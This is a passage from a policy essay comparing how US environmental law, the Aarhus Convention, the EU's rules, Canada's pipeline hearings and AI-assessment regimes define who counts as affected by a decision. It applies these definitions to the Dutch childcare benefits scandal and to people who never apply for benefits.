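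President Trump revoked Executive Order 12898 on 21 January 2025, a day after revoking President Biden's broader order on environmental justice. The Council on Environmental Quality then advised agencies to avoid discussing the environmental justice implications of their actions, according to Kranz and Perls. It also told them to avoid the concept of cumulative effects, which had sometimes revealed the combined burden from several sources. An agency must still consider foreseeable environmental effects on people's health, including the health of poor people. But Executive Order 12898 no longer requires it to check whether the 500 people beside the depot are poorer than the rest of the town.

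### The federal rules in December 2026

For nearly 50 years, most of the detail about NEPA reviews came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality had written for the whole government. They distinguished direct effects, which happen at the same time and place as the action, from indirect effects, which come later or further away but are still foreseeable. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew these regulations, effective 11 April 2025. The council made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026, having concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures have been the main working framework since then.

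Agencies must now follow NEPA, the Supreme Court's rulings and their own procedures. The council still publishes non-binding guidance. In the September 2025 version, quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the council repeats the limits from *Seven County* and tells agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand". Agencies' procedures can differ, so two agencies could draw different boundaries around similar projects, as the majority in *Finch* feared two local councils might.

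On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a new law that applies to NEPA reviews, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). It is meant to speed up approvals for both renewable and fossil fuel projects, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). It is worth checking the 2023 wording about foreseeable effects against the new Act before applying that wording to a project.

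### From places to data

NEPA itself would rarely require an agency to study the people its software affects. *Metropolitan Edison* gives an example close to an automated benefits system. If the federal health department set standards so strict that many perfectly adequate hospitals closed, sick people might lose their care and die. The department would still not need an environmental impact statement for those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment. The same reasoning applies to a tool that wrongly stops people's benefits, although the data centre that runs it may need a review if it depends on a federal permit.

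The method is more useful to software assessors than the statute is. If a bank traced the consequences of its lending, it would identify the baker's employee as affected, whether or not he was a client, a data subject or the subject of the decision. The bank would also have to define its action honestly. If it defined the action as calculating a score, it could treat every refusal as a loan officer's separate decision and find that its software affected almost nobody. Canada's immigration department did something similar when it rated only the sorting of visa applications, not the decisions that followed.

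Drawing an affected area works much less well. Suppose the bank's software wrongly records that the baker missed a payment, and the bank sends the record to a credit bureau. A landlord 500 miles away might then refuse her a flat, while her next-door neighbour notices nothing. To find the harm, an assessor has to trace which institutions receive the record and what they do with it. Census figures won't help much either, because they show who lives in a place, not who works for a particular borrower. The nearest precedent is the 1997 guidance on scattered people with a shared exposure, a category that could include everyone whose records pass through the same faulty system.

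The courts' limits would also give conflicting answers about the landlord. The bank can correct the record or decline to send it, so it couldn't use the test in *Public Citizen* to justify ignoring the lost flat. Under *Seven County*, it could argue that letting a flat is a separate activity by someone it doesn't control. *Finch* suggests that the answer depends on how predictable the later use is. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model is a little like the steelmaker, since its customers might use the model for almost anything. The bank has less of an excuse, because landlords are well known to use credit records.

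The rule about fear would be a particularly bad one to copy. A mother who hears that a fraud detector has wrongly flagged other parents may stop claiming a benefit she is entitled to. The system has made no decision about her and may hold no data on her. An assessor who followed *Metropolitan Edison* would leave her out because her only connection to the system is her perception of a risk, even though she loses as much money as a parent whose claim was wrongly rejected.

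## Who may take part in an environmental decision

American courts have limited which indirect effects an agency must study, but those limits do not determine who may speak to the agency. Countries have different rules on who may take part. In most of Europe, someone can take part in a decision about a quarry because they fish in the river below it. In Canada between 2012 and 2019, the energy regulator had to hear people only if a pipeline would directly affect them.

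### The public concerned

A group of mainly European governments signed the Aarhus Convention in Denmark in June 1998. It covers access to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to the courts. The EU and the UK are parties, but the United States and Canada are not.

Article 2(5) of the Centre for International Law's *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998) defines "the public concerned" as the public "affected or likely to be affected by, or having an interest in," an environmental decision. Organisations that promote environmental protection count as having an interest if they meet whatever requirements national law sets. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, has almost the same definition.

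The "public" without "concerned" means any person or organisation. The two terms matter because they carry different rights.

| Right | Who has it under the convention | Who has it under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice of a proposal | The public concerned | The public |
| Access to the documents | The public concerned | The public concerned |
| Commenting before the decision | The public | The public concerned |
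| Challenging the decision in court | Members of the public concerned with a sufficient interest or, in some countries, an impaired right | The same |

The directive seems to let only the public concerned comment on an assessment report, and they must have at least 30 days to do so. But the convention also binds EU countries, and its Compliance Committee, which examines complaints against governments, has found that authorities can't limit comments to this group. Authorities must take due account of the comments, but nobody gets a veto.

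*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the Committee's main findings, which interpret "the public concerned" broadly. Tenants generally count, even on short lets. A "mere factual interest" is enough, such as an angler's interest in keeping a river fishable or a birdwatcher's in protecting nests. People who have expressed an interest without giving a reason may also count.

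For nuclear power stations, the Committee considers how bad an accident could be as well as how likely it is, so people far away can qualify to take part even if an accident is very unlikely. Article 27 of the AI Act might not cover such people.

The Committee also considers the perceptions and concerns of people living within range of an accident. This is compatible with the American ruling on Three Mile Island, which was about the effects an agency must study, because an authority can let frightened residents speak without having to study their fear.

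### Why an interest can be enough

People take part before the authority decides, when the effects are still uncertain. If residents had to prove that a quarry's dust would reach them before they could comment on the quarry, they would need the results of the study they hoped to influence. Accepting an interest in the decision as enough to take part is one way to avoid this instance of the assessor's regress.

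Some environmental damage also has no obvious human victim. If a quarry kills the fish in a public river, perhaps nobody loses property or falls ill. Without a rule that automatically gives environmental organisations an interest, there might be no one entitled to object.

The convention's preamble gives further reasons for participation, including better decisions, more accountable authorities and stronger public support for the outcome. These reasons also apply to people the decision would not harm. For example, a retired engineer who finds an error in the quarry's drainage plan helps the authority whether or not her own cellar would flood.

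If having an interest is enough to take part, nearly everyone could qualify. This matters less than in Goodin's argument about voting, because participants can only inform and criticise, so admitting another one mainly takes up more of the authority's time.

### Two thousand members in Stockholm

The phrase "any requirements under national law" lets governments decide which environmental organisations qualify, and a strict requirement can exclude most of them. Sweden allowed an environmental association to appeal against a development permit only if its stated purpose was to protect nature, it had been active in the country for three years and it had at least 2,000 members.

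The City of Stockholm wanted to put electric cables in a tunnel about a kilometre long, which meant pumping out groundwater and returning it to the rock. The regional authority concluded that the works were likely to have significant environmental effects, but an environmental court approved them in 2006. A local association, Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening, appealed. The appeal court rejected the case because the association had too few members, and the Swedish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the membership requirement was lawful.

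In the CJEU's *Case C-263/08 Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening v Stockholms kommun genom dess marknämnd* (2009), Sweden's government argued that local groups already had plenty of opportunity to take part before the decision. The court replied that commenting on a proposal and challenging the final decision have different purposes, so a generous right to comment can't excuse a restrictive rule on who may bring a challenge.

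The other argument was that a small association could ask a larger one to appeal on its behalf. Only two associations in Sweden had enough members. The court observed that they might have little interest in a small project and would have to choose among many requests, using criteria that nobody could review. It held that the directive ruled out the 2,000-member requirement. The Swedish Supreme Court then set aside the decision to dismiss the appeal, according to InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties.

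The court accepted that a minimum membership might help to show that an association exists and is active. But a threshold of 2,000 members excludes associations by size, which has little to do with how badly a project affects a place. If the tunnel had run under a neighbourhood of 1,500 people, the local association would have been too small to appeal even if every resident had joined.

A rule can exclude organisations on grounds other than size. German law allowed a challenge only from someone whose individual rights were at stake, which an association defending a habitat could rarely show. According to FLAC, an Irish legal rights organisation, the Court of Justice ruled that this requirement could not keep environmental organisations out either.

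### People across a border

The Espoo Convention, signed in 1991, covers projects that may cause significant harm in another country. The government planning or approving the project must notify the other government no later than it informs its own public. If the other government wants to take part, people in the area likely to be affected must get an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one given to the public in the project's home country. Article 7 of the EU directive sets up a similar procedure between member states.

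This procedure depends on the two governments. If neither raises the matter, people across the border may never hear of the project. The Aarhus Convention partly addresses this by prohibiting discrimination by citizenship, nationality or place of residence.

The Compliance Committee relied on that rule in a case about Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England. There had been no Espoo procedure with Germany. Schneider and Andrusevych report that the Committee therefore considered the British authorities alone responsible for ensuring that the public concerned could participate, both in Britain and abroad. In a later case, the Committee had no doubt that people in Portugal were among the public concerned by the Almaraz nuclear plant in Spain, 100 kilometres from the border.

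### Canada's "directly affected" test

Until 2012, Canada's National Energy Board, which regulated pipelines crossing provincial or national borders, had to consider objections from "any interested person". Saunders and Lim, two of the Board's lawyers, explain in *The National Energy Board's Participation Framework* that it usually let people participate at whatever level they requested. Some became intervenors, who could submit evidence and question the company, and others wrote a letter of comment. Most hearings attracted fewer than 30 would-be intervenors, but a few were much larger. One about a power line for the company Sumas Energy 2 had more than 400 intervenors and drew 22,000 letters.

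Parliament changed the test in 2012, partly in response to long delays in reviewing large pipelines. The Board now had to hear anyone who, in its opinion, was "directly affected" by whether an application was granted or refused. It could also choose to hear people with "relevant information or expertise". These categories match Saunders and Lim's two reasons for hearing anyone, which are fairness to people a decision could hurt and usefulness to the people making it.

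The best-known use of the new test was the review of Trans Mountain, a plan to expand an oil pipeline between Edmonton and the Vancouver area. The company filed a 15,000-page application in December 2013, and people could apply to take part from 15 January to 12 February 2014. The National Energy Board (2014) admitted 400 intervenors and 1,250 commenters. According to figures from the Georgia Strait Alliance, an environmental group, 452 of the commenters had asked to be intervenors.

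The table compares this hearing with an earlier one about Enbridge's Line 9B pipeline and a later one that reconsidered part of the Trans Mountain review.

| Hearing | Applied | Admitted as requested | Allowed only a letter | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 9B, 2013 | 177 | 158 | 11 | 8 (5%) |
| Trans Mountain, 2014 | 2,118 | 1,198 | 452 | 468 (22%) |
| Trans Mountain reconsideration, 2018 | 123 | 98 | Not reported | 25 (20%) |

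The Line 9B figures come from the Federal Court of Appeal's *Forest Ethics Advocacy Association v. National Energy Board* (2014), and those for 2018 from Global News' *NEB grants intervener status to 98 groups*. They don't isolate the effect of the test, because Trans Mountain was unusually controversial and would have drawn many applicants under any rule. They also leave out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

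### Why the Board refused people

To decide whether a pipeline directly affected someone, the Board considered how they used the area, how the project would change the environment there, and how that change would affect their use. It accepted financial interests and traditional Indigenous uses of land, but not a general concern for the public interest. A group of residents argued that Trans Mountain directly affected everyone in Greater Vancouver, and the Board disagreed.

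The Board's choice of issues further narrowed who could speak. It had decided not to consider the effects of producing or burning the oil, the same effects that divided the American and British courts in *Seven County* and *Finch*. Someone concerned only about climate change therefore had no relevant effect to point to.

The test kept out supporters of the pipeline as well as opponents. The BC Chamber of Commerce, which favoured it, asked to be an intervenor but was allowed only to submit a letter, according to Ball (2014). The BOE Report, an energy news site, lists a member of parliament, the City of Fort St. John, the Business Council of British Columbia and the campaign group Dogwood Initiative among those refused altogether.

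In the Line 9B hearing, the Board refused to let Donna Sinclair take part. She objected partly on religious grounds, calling a spill an insult to her "sense of the holy". She and the campaign group Forest Ethics went to the Federal Court of Appeal. The court upheld her exclusion and called Forest Ethics a classic "busybody", because it was challenging decisions in a hearing it had never tried to join. Under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental organisation that met the national requirements would automatically have had a sufficient interest. After *Djurgården*, a court in the EU couldn't have refused it a review for not taking part in the earlier procedure.

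### After 2019

In 2019, Parliament dropped the requirement that people show a project would directly affect them before they could take part. Under the Impact Assessment Act, the federal assessment agency had to give the public a meaningful opportunity to participate. A companion law replaced the National Energy Board with a new regulator and let any member of the public make representations about a proposed pipeline, in a manner the regulator specified. This law more clearly widened the right to comment than the right to question a company, because the regulator could still limit most people to written comments.

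It is hard to tell how much difference the 2019 change made. Refusals showed who was excluded under the old test, but an agency that accepts comments from everyone has no refusals to count. Comparing who took part in similar projects before and after 2019 would be more useful, but there is little evidence of that kind.

### The duty to consult Indigenous peoples

Indigenous peoples in Canada have a claim to consultation that doesn't depend on any test for public hearings. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 protects existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the government must consult when it knows that such a right may exist and is considering a step that might adversely affect it.

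How much consultation the government owes still depends partly on the possible harm to the right. Notice and a discussion may be enough if the claim is weak and the possible harm minor, but a strong claim and a serious threat call for much more. In either case, a First Nation doesn't have to apply to be heard or show that a project will injure particular members. The government must approach the nation, and it owes the duty to consult to the nation as a whole.

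The Canadian government consulted First Nations about the Trans Mountain pipeline in three phases between 2013 and November 2016, according to the Federal Court of Appeal. In August 2018 the court cancelled the government's approval of the pipeline, partly because officials in the last phase had mostly taken notes instead of discussing solutions. The Coldwater Indian Band, for example, was worried about the aquifer that supplied its reserve's drinking water. The court also found that the National Energy Board had wrongly left tanker traffic out of its definition of the project, which led to the 2018 reconsideration. The government consulted again and reapproved the pipeline in June 2019, so the duty to consult gave the nations a right to a serious discussion but no veto.

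### Narrow or broad entry

The Board justified limiting who could take part mainly on grounds of time and relevance. In October 2014 it rejected a claim that the test violated freedom of expression. According to the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais' summary, *NEB Finds That An "Untrammeled Right" Of The Public To Open Expression* (2014), the Board reasoned that a broader test would make the hearing unmanageable and make it harder for directly affected people to participate meaningfully.

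This concern about live hearings is reasonable. If all 2,118 applicants had questioned the company for 20 minutes each, the questioning would have taken about 118 six-hour days, compared with about 22 for 400 intervenors. The Board had 15 months for the entire review.

Many intervenors do very little. Saunders and Lim report that more than 200 joined the review of another pipeline, Northern Gateway, but only about 50 remained active after filing their first written evidence. Letters take even less hearing time, and the Northern Gateway panel received more than 9,000. Accepting letters from the 468 people and groups the Board refused in the Trans Mountain case would probably have caused little delay.

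Restricting participation also has drawbacks, because applicants have to explain their interest, officials have to judge it, and people who are refused may sue. Some people who objected to the Trans Mountain rulings pursued the matter until September 2015, when the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear it. Officials may also have to repeat the process if plans change. After the company proposed a new route through Burnaby Mountain, the National Energy Board (2014) had to run a second round of applications for people the new section might affect.

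The case for broad participation rests on local knowledge and legitimacy. A 2008 review by the US National Research Council concluded that participation improves both the quality and the legitimacy of environmental decisions when it is done well. That condition matters because thousands of identical letters may give an authority little new information. Coldwater's aquifer is a better example of local knowledge that outsiders can miss, although the band's right to be consulted didn't come from an open comment period.

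This evidence gives good reason to limit the right to question witnesses, but little reason to refuse written comments. An authority could accept comments from everyone and, in line with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, give more time to people with a lot to lose. It could do the same for people with specialist evidence.

### What the AI rules lack

None of the AI regimes gives the public a general right to comment on an assessment before an organisation starts using a system. A Canadian department can answer "no" to the consultation questions in its questionnaire, recital 96 of the EU's AI Act only suggests involving stakeholders, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The public also has no general right to be notified early or to see the documents while the organisation can still change its plans. Canada publishes finished assessments, but by then the main choices may be settled.

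Organisations that consult usually choose whom to invite. The Aarhus Compliance Committee has found that discussions in closed groups, such as professional or advisory bodies, can't replace participation that is open to all of the public concerned. A bank that invited three experts and a consumer group to discuss its loan-scoring system would follow recital 96 but wouldn't meet that standard.

The AI rules also don't give organisations the automatic interest that environmental groups have. A trade union or civil liberties group could complain under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, but Article 27 doesn't entitle it to go to court over an assessment that left people out. The rules have no equivalent of the Espoo procedure for people in another country either. Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples is the main exception, because it comes from the constitution and applies to government conduct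 in general. If a federal department planned to use software to allocate fishing licences, and this might adversely affect a treaty right to fish, the duty could apply whatever the questionnaire required.

Extending these rights to decisions about AI would require a different way of notifying people. The EU directive suggests posting notices within a certain radius of a site or publishing them in local newspapers, which suits a quarry but not a loan-scoring system that affects people across a country. A public register of planned systems, searchable by the kind of decision they support, would work better. A union could then find the bank's plans and comment on them without proving that any of its members worked for a small borrower.

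## One benefits scandal under each definition

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is useful for comparing these definitions because it harmed many people who had never claimed the benefit. The state first compensated the parents who had claimed it, and later their children, former partners and surviving relatives. These later groups are linked third parties, harmed through their tie to a parent.

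### How a claim became a debt

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated how officials used claimants' nationality. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked some claims afterwards, so a parent could have to repay money she had already spent on a nursery.

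From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to help choose which claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored claims by how likely they were to be inaccurate. It was self-learning, so it could change how it worked based on earlier cases without a programmer writing the changes. An official reviewed claims with high scores by hand and decided what to do.

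One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found this input gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Another input was how long the claimant had held a citizen service number. Immigrants receive theirs when they register in the country, so a recent number can be a proxy for having been born abroad. The tax authority removed citizenship from the model in July 2018. Two years later the data protection authority ruled that using it had been discriminatory and unnecessary, since less intrusive methods were available.

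Most of the financial damage came from what officials did after the check. Until October 2019, the tax authority generally treated entitlement as all or nothing. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, with the state paying €9,000 and the parent responsible for €1,000. If she couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200, officials could reclaim the whole €9,000. If they also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused her a personal payment plan.

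Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes how the scandal affected one family. The tax authority reclaimed large sums from a mother for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. She had to repay some directly, and officials deducted the rest from her other benefits, including those for rent and healthcare. Each deduction left less money to cover the next, and the family fell into serious financial need.

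Tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Some of these families also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently come home from a foster family. It also reports that the authorities will not for now re-examine the files of all the children removed, despite an earlier promise. The number of removals caused by the reclaims is hard to determine. Care workers often hadn't properly analysed why a family was in trouble, so the files may not show what part debt played.

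### Harm from the model and harm from the policy

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. One way to separate the model's effects from those of the surrounding policy is to imagine changing either the model or the policy while keeping the other the same.

The model mainly influenced who came under suspicion, and the recovery rules mainly determined how much they lost. If the tax authority had picked claims to check at random but kept those rules, it would still have ruined families over small gaps in their paperwork, though without singling out foreigners. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the disputed part of the benefit, in affordable instalments, non-Dutch parents would still have faced discriminatory checks, though far fewer people would have fallen deep into debt.

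Two cases support this division. Nextens, a Dutch publisher of tax information, reports the first, in which a single mother of four had received too much benefit for 2012 to 2014. The tax authority kept refusing her a payment plan. From early 2018 she felt forced to work fewer hours, because with a full-time job she risked having her wages seized and her new childcare benefit withheld. A court awarded her €6,500 for lost income. A perfectly accurate model would not have prevented this harm, because the overpayment was real.

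In the other case, parents came under suspicion in a way that didn't depend on the model. In 2016 a childminder agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit, almost all of them people of foreign origin. The model's citizenship input recorded only whether someone was Dutch, so it couldn't have distinguished a parent with Dutch and Moroccan nationality from one with only Dutch nationality.

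An assessor who examined only the score would have had a good chance of finding the discrimination against non-Dutch claimants. To find the harm to their children, the assessor would also have had to ask what happened to families after officials decided to reclaim the money.

### Whom the state recognised, and when

The cabinet promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each in December 2020. The law on the recovery operation, which took effect in November 2022, added a scheme for children. Invitations to former partners followed in September 2023. The figures below are as of 31 December 2025 and come from *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report by the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation.

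| Group | Who qualifies | Payment | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Claimants whom the authorities wronged and who applied by the end of 2023, with exceptions for excusable delay | At least €30,000 | 69,577 applied; 43,753 recognised |
| Children | Children and foster children of recognised parents, of their partners and of recognised former partners | Up to €10,000, depending on age on 1 July 2023 | 122,715 known; 115,368 paid |
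| Former partners | People who were once a recognised parent's partner for benefit purposes and meet the law's other criteria | €10,000 | 8,434 applied; 5,261 paid |
| Relatives of parents who died (from January 2025) | People with a legal claim through a wronged parent | Depends on the parent's rights and how far the case had got | 1,162 relatives of 541 parents; 305 had a final decision |
| People wronged over other benefits (from early 2025) | Recipients of rent, healthcare or child-related benefits whom officials wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence, or treated with bias in group investigations | Varies | About 4,800 paid |

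A separate scheme recognised more than 560 relatives of children who had died. They received the amount the child would have been paid.

A parent's compensation includes 25% of the sum she wrongly lost, plus €500 for every six months the problem lasted, subject to the €30,000 minimum. The average award was about €40,400. Around 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, failed a quick first check and succeeded only after a fuller review, in which they could say more about what had happened to them.

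A mistake in the first check also affected linked third parties, because a child or former partner qualifies only once the state has recognised the parent. Children are then entitled to the money automatically, but former partners had to apply.

The state may also have recognised parents who didn't qualify. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the reviews, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). In July the state secretary accepted in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that parliament had good reason to ask about this. If NRC's figure is right, many of the 122,715 children also qualified through a parent who shouldn't have. The totals therefore count the people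 the state recognised, who aren't necessarily the people it harmed.

By the end of 2025, 1,656 families who had left the Netherlands, living in 45 countries, had registered for help with matters such as work, housing and care. Only parents who had moved by the end of 2021 could get this help. A bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would give parents abroad the same conditions and deadlines for it as parents in the Netherlands, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

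Palmen's report lists no compensation scheme for childcare providers, such as the nursery in Almere. A nursery can lose fees when its customers lose their benefit, and its staff can lose hours. Childcare businesses are plausibly uncompensated victims, but this has not been proven because it is unclear how much they lost. The schemes also leave open whether the state owes anything to people merely because a discriminatory model selected them for checking.

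### Do children have a claim of their own?

The payment to children is a gesture of support and does not compensate them for what they lost. Rechtbank Midden-Nederland (2025), a district court, describes two children who each received €10,000 and a letter of acknowledgement. Compensation for further losses goes to the parent on behalf of the whole family. For example, if a student borrowed money because her mother had lost income, the mother receives the compensation for that income. Palmen planned to remind parents that they could use this compensation to help repay a child's student loan, but the student still depends on her mother to pass it on.

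On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held that the state was liable to the children of the mother whose benefits it had reclaimed for eight years. According to Blik op nieuws, the court first found that the rules the state had broken protected the mother as the applicant and didn't cover her children's losses. It then found that the state had broken a separate, unwritten duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to consider the interests of children involved in their decisions. These children depended on the family's income, and officials could have foreseen how such large reclaims would affect it.

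The first step resembles a definition based on the client, and the second one based on foreseeable effects. But the court called the case exceptional and stressed that it had not established liability to every child in the scandal. It had not yet decided what the children had lost, and it urged both sides to settle. Three members of parliament questioned the state secretary about the ruling on 3 December (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

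### The five definitions applied before launch

The writer applied the five definitions to this case in the table below. No Dutch authority made any of these assessments before the model's launch. The tax authority's managers adopted a data protection impact assessment for the model only in March 2021, two months after the government resigned.

The table assumes that the assessor examined every step from the score to the recovery of the money. It also sets aside environmental law's requirement for a physical change or an environmental decision, which a benefits model wouldn't meet. "Clearly in" means the ordinary meaning of the definition's words covers the group, even if no court has confirmed it.

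| People | Client (Canada) | Category likely to be affected (EU) | Directly or indirectly affected (NIST) | Reach of foreseeable effects (US environmental law) | Public concerned (Aarhus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who claimed | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in |
| Their children | Out | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in |
| Their partners, including those who later separated | Arguable | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in | Clearly in |
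| Children taken into care | Out | Arguable | Clearly in | Arguable | Clearly in |
| Relatives of parents who later died | Arguable | Arguable | Clearly in | Arguable | Arguable |
| Childcare workers | Out | Arguable | Clearly in | Arguable | Clearly in |
| Childcare businesses | Out | Out | Clearly in | Arguable | Clearly in |

The table omits people wronged over other benefits. They were claimants themselves, so whether they count as affected depends mainly on which benefits the assessment covered. The reasons for the arguable entries follow.

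| People | Definition | Why the answer is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Client | The tax authority uses a partner's income to set the benefit, but its decision is about the parent's claim. |
| Children taken into care | Category likely to be affected | Removal is unlikely for any one child, but may be likely for somebody among hundreds of thousands of households. |
| Children taken into care | Foreseeable effects | Another authority decides on the removal, which would matter under *Seven County*, while *Finch* points towards asking how predictable that decision was. |
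| Relatives of parents who died | Client | An heir who takes over the claim may count as a representative, but other relatives would not. |
| Relatives of parents who died | Category likely to be affected | Some claimants will die in debt, but the model's use has only a loose connection to relatives outside the household. |
| Relatives of parents who died | Foreseeable effects | An assessor could foresee debts complicating an estate, but the relatives' other losses depend on events the tax authority doesn't control. |
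| Relatives of parents who died | Public concerned | Before the launch, relatives living elsewhere would probably have to rely on having an interest in the decision, which few would realise they had. |
| Childcare workers | Category likely to be affected | Their jobs are at risk only if many parents at the same nursery lose the benefit. |
| Childcare workers | Foreseeable effects | Parents choose whether to withdraw a child, although a parent without the benefit may have no real choice. |
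| Childcare businesses | Foreseeable effects | Their lost fees depend on the same choice by parents, and on how quickly other families take the places. |

### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions disagree most about the claimants' children. Of the five, only Canada's definition of a client excludes them. The Dutch state knew of nearly three eligible children for every parent it recognised, so an assessor who described only clients would have missed most of the people the state later decided to pay.

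These results depend heavily on including the recovery of the money. If the assessment had covered only the sorting of claims, as Canada's did for visa applications, whether the children counted as affected would have been arguable under both the EU definition and the environmental one.

NIST's definition includes every group in the table, so it is the least likely to omit anyone but also the least helpful for setting priorities. The child who lost her home and the nursery that lost a customer have the same entry. The EU and environmental definitions make more distinctions, but some of their entries are arguable. Under the EU's wording, these mostly depend on whether the harm is likely, while under American environmental law they more often depend on whether another person's decision breaks the causal connection between the system and the harm.

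The Aarhus definition would have been most useful to people who could notice a pattern. A mother who received a demand for repayment knew about her own case, but the Almere nursery could see that half its parents had lost their benefit and that nearly all of them had foreign backgrounds. A right to comment before launch would have given childcare organisations an official way to warn about the recovery rules, although they couldn't yet have had this evidence about the model. Young children would formally have had the same right, but no realistic way to use it.

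A broad definition would have helped some groups only if the assessor had thought of them. This is less true of children and partners, who were already in the tax authority's records because it needed to know which children were in childcare and what a partner earned to calculate the benefit. The state still took almost two years after the €30,000 promise to put the children's scheme into law, and almost another year to start inviting former partners. Some of that delay may have come from drafting laws and setting up payments rather than from overlooking anyone.

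The claim records would have been much less useful for finding a nursery worker or an adult son who would later have to settle his mother's case. The EU wording might cover both, and NIST's clearly does, but an assessor in 2013 would not have known from either definition to look for them.

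## People the definitions leave out

There are three reasons an assessment can miss someone the system harms. The definition may exclude them, as Canada's term "client" excludes a claimant's child. The organisation may have no duty to assess anything, like an EU supermarket that buys hiring software. Or the definition and the duty may both cover them, but the assessor doesn't name them. The remedy depends on the reason, because a better definition won't help the supermarket's applicants, and a wider duty won't help people whom assessors overlook.

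Omissions by assessors are the hardest to prove because few organisations publish assessments detailed enough to check. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) offers indirect evidence from a survey of 130 people who build AI systems. Of these, 32% reported that their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people in its development. Similarly, 28% reported that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. One interviewee who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group said managers cared only about bad press.

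These developers had thought about the people outside the definition but had not asked them anything, so a longer definition would not have changed much. The survey is limited as evidence about assessments because most of the sample came from a paid survey site, and the people who build a system often don't write its assessment.

A list of affected people can also shrink after someone has drawn it up. Tantalaki (2025), in *ECHO*, started from a generated list for a hiring system that included applicants' families, trade unions and other companies in the industry. To keep a survey manageable, the study retained only applicants, marginalised applicants, the developer and the hiring company. That is reasonable for a research project, but an official with a short form and a deadline is under the same pressure to shorten the list.

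### People who never apply or leave no record

In October 2018 the US government proposed to count more public benefits, including food and housing assistance, against immigrants who applied for permanent residence (a green card). That December the Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed adults in immigrant families. About one in seven reported that they or a relative had avoided a benefit programme during the year for fear of losing the chance to get a green card. In low-income families it was about one in five. The rule did not take effect until February 2020, so nobody had been denied a green card because of it when the survey was done.

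A fraud detector with a bad reputation could frighten people away from claiming benefits, and the usual statistics would not reveal it. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and 140 of them are too scared to claim. If the system correctly approves the other 860, its rate of wrongful refusals is zero.

Other people are missing because nobody has recorded anything about them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, estimated that about 7 million American adults had no credit record in 2020. A lender that uses credit records to decide whom to send offers will never contact them. They are also difficult to count. In 2025, the bureau concluded that its earlier estimate of 26 million for 2010 was roughly twice the true number.

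Canada's rules use the word "client", which excludes people who never apply, because no decision is made about them. The EU's data protection assessment uses "data subject", which excludes people without a record. Canada's rules also exclude some of the systems that might discourage people from applying. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the directive does not cover a chatbot that directs a client to government websites. If the chatbot sends an eligible woman to the wrong page and she gives up, the department has nothing to assess because it has made no decision about her.

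Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has no such wording, and NIST expressly includes people who do not interact with a system. An organisation using either could list "people who may stop claiming", and if it doesn't, the assessor is responsible for the omission. Kallina and colleagues' survey makes such omissions seem likely, but no assessment under Article 27 has yet been published that could confirm this.

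One reason to include non-applicants is that a system can do more harm by deterring people from applying than by making mistakes, and improving its accuracy won't necessarily reduce that deterrence. Data & Society makes a similar point about facial recognition, which can discourage people from attending a protest even when it works as intended.

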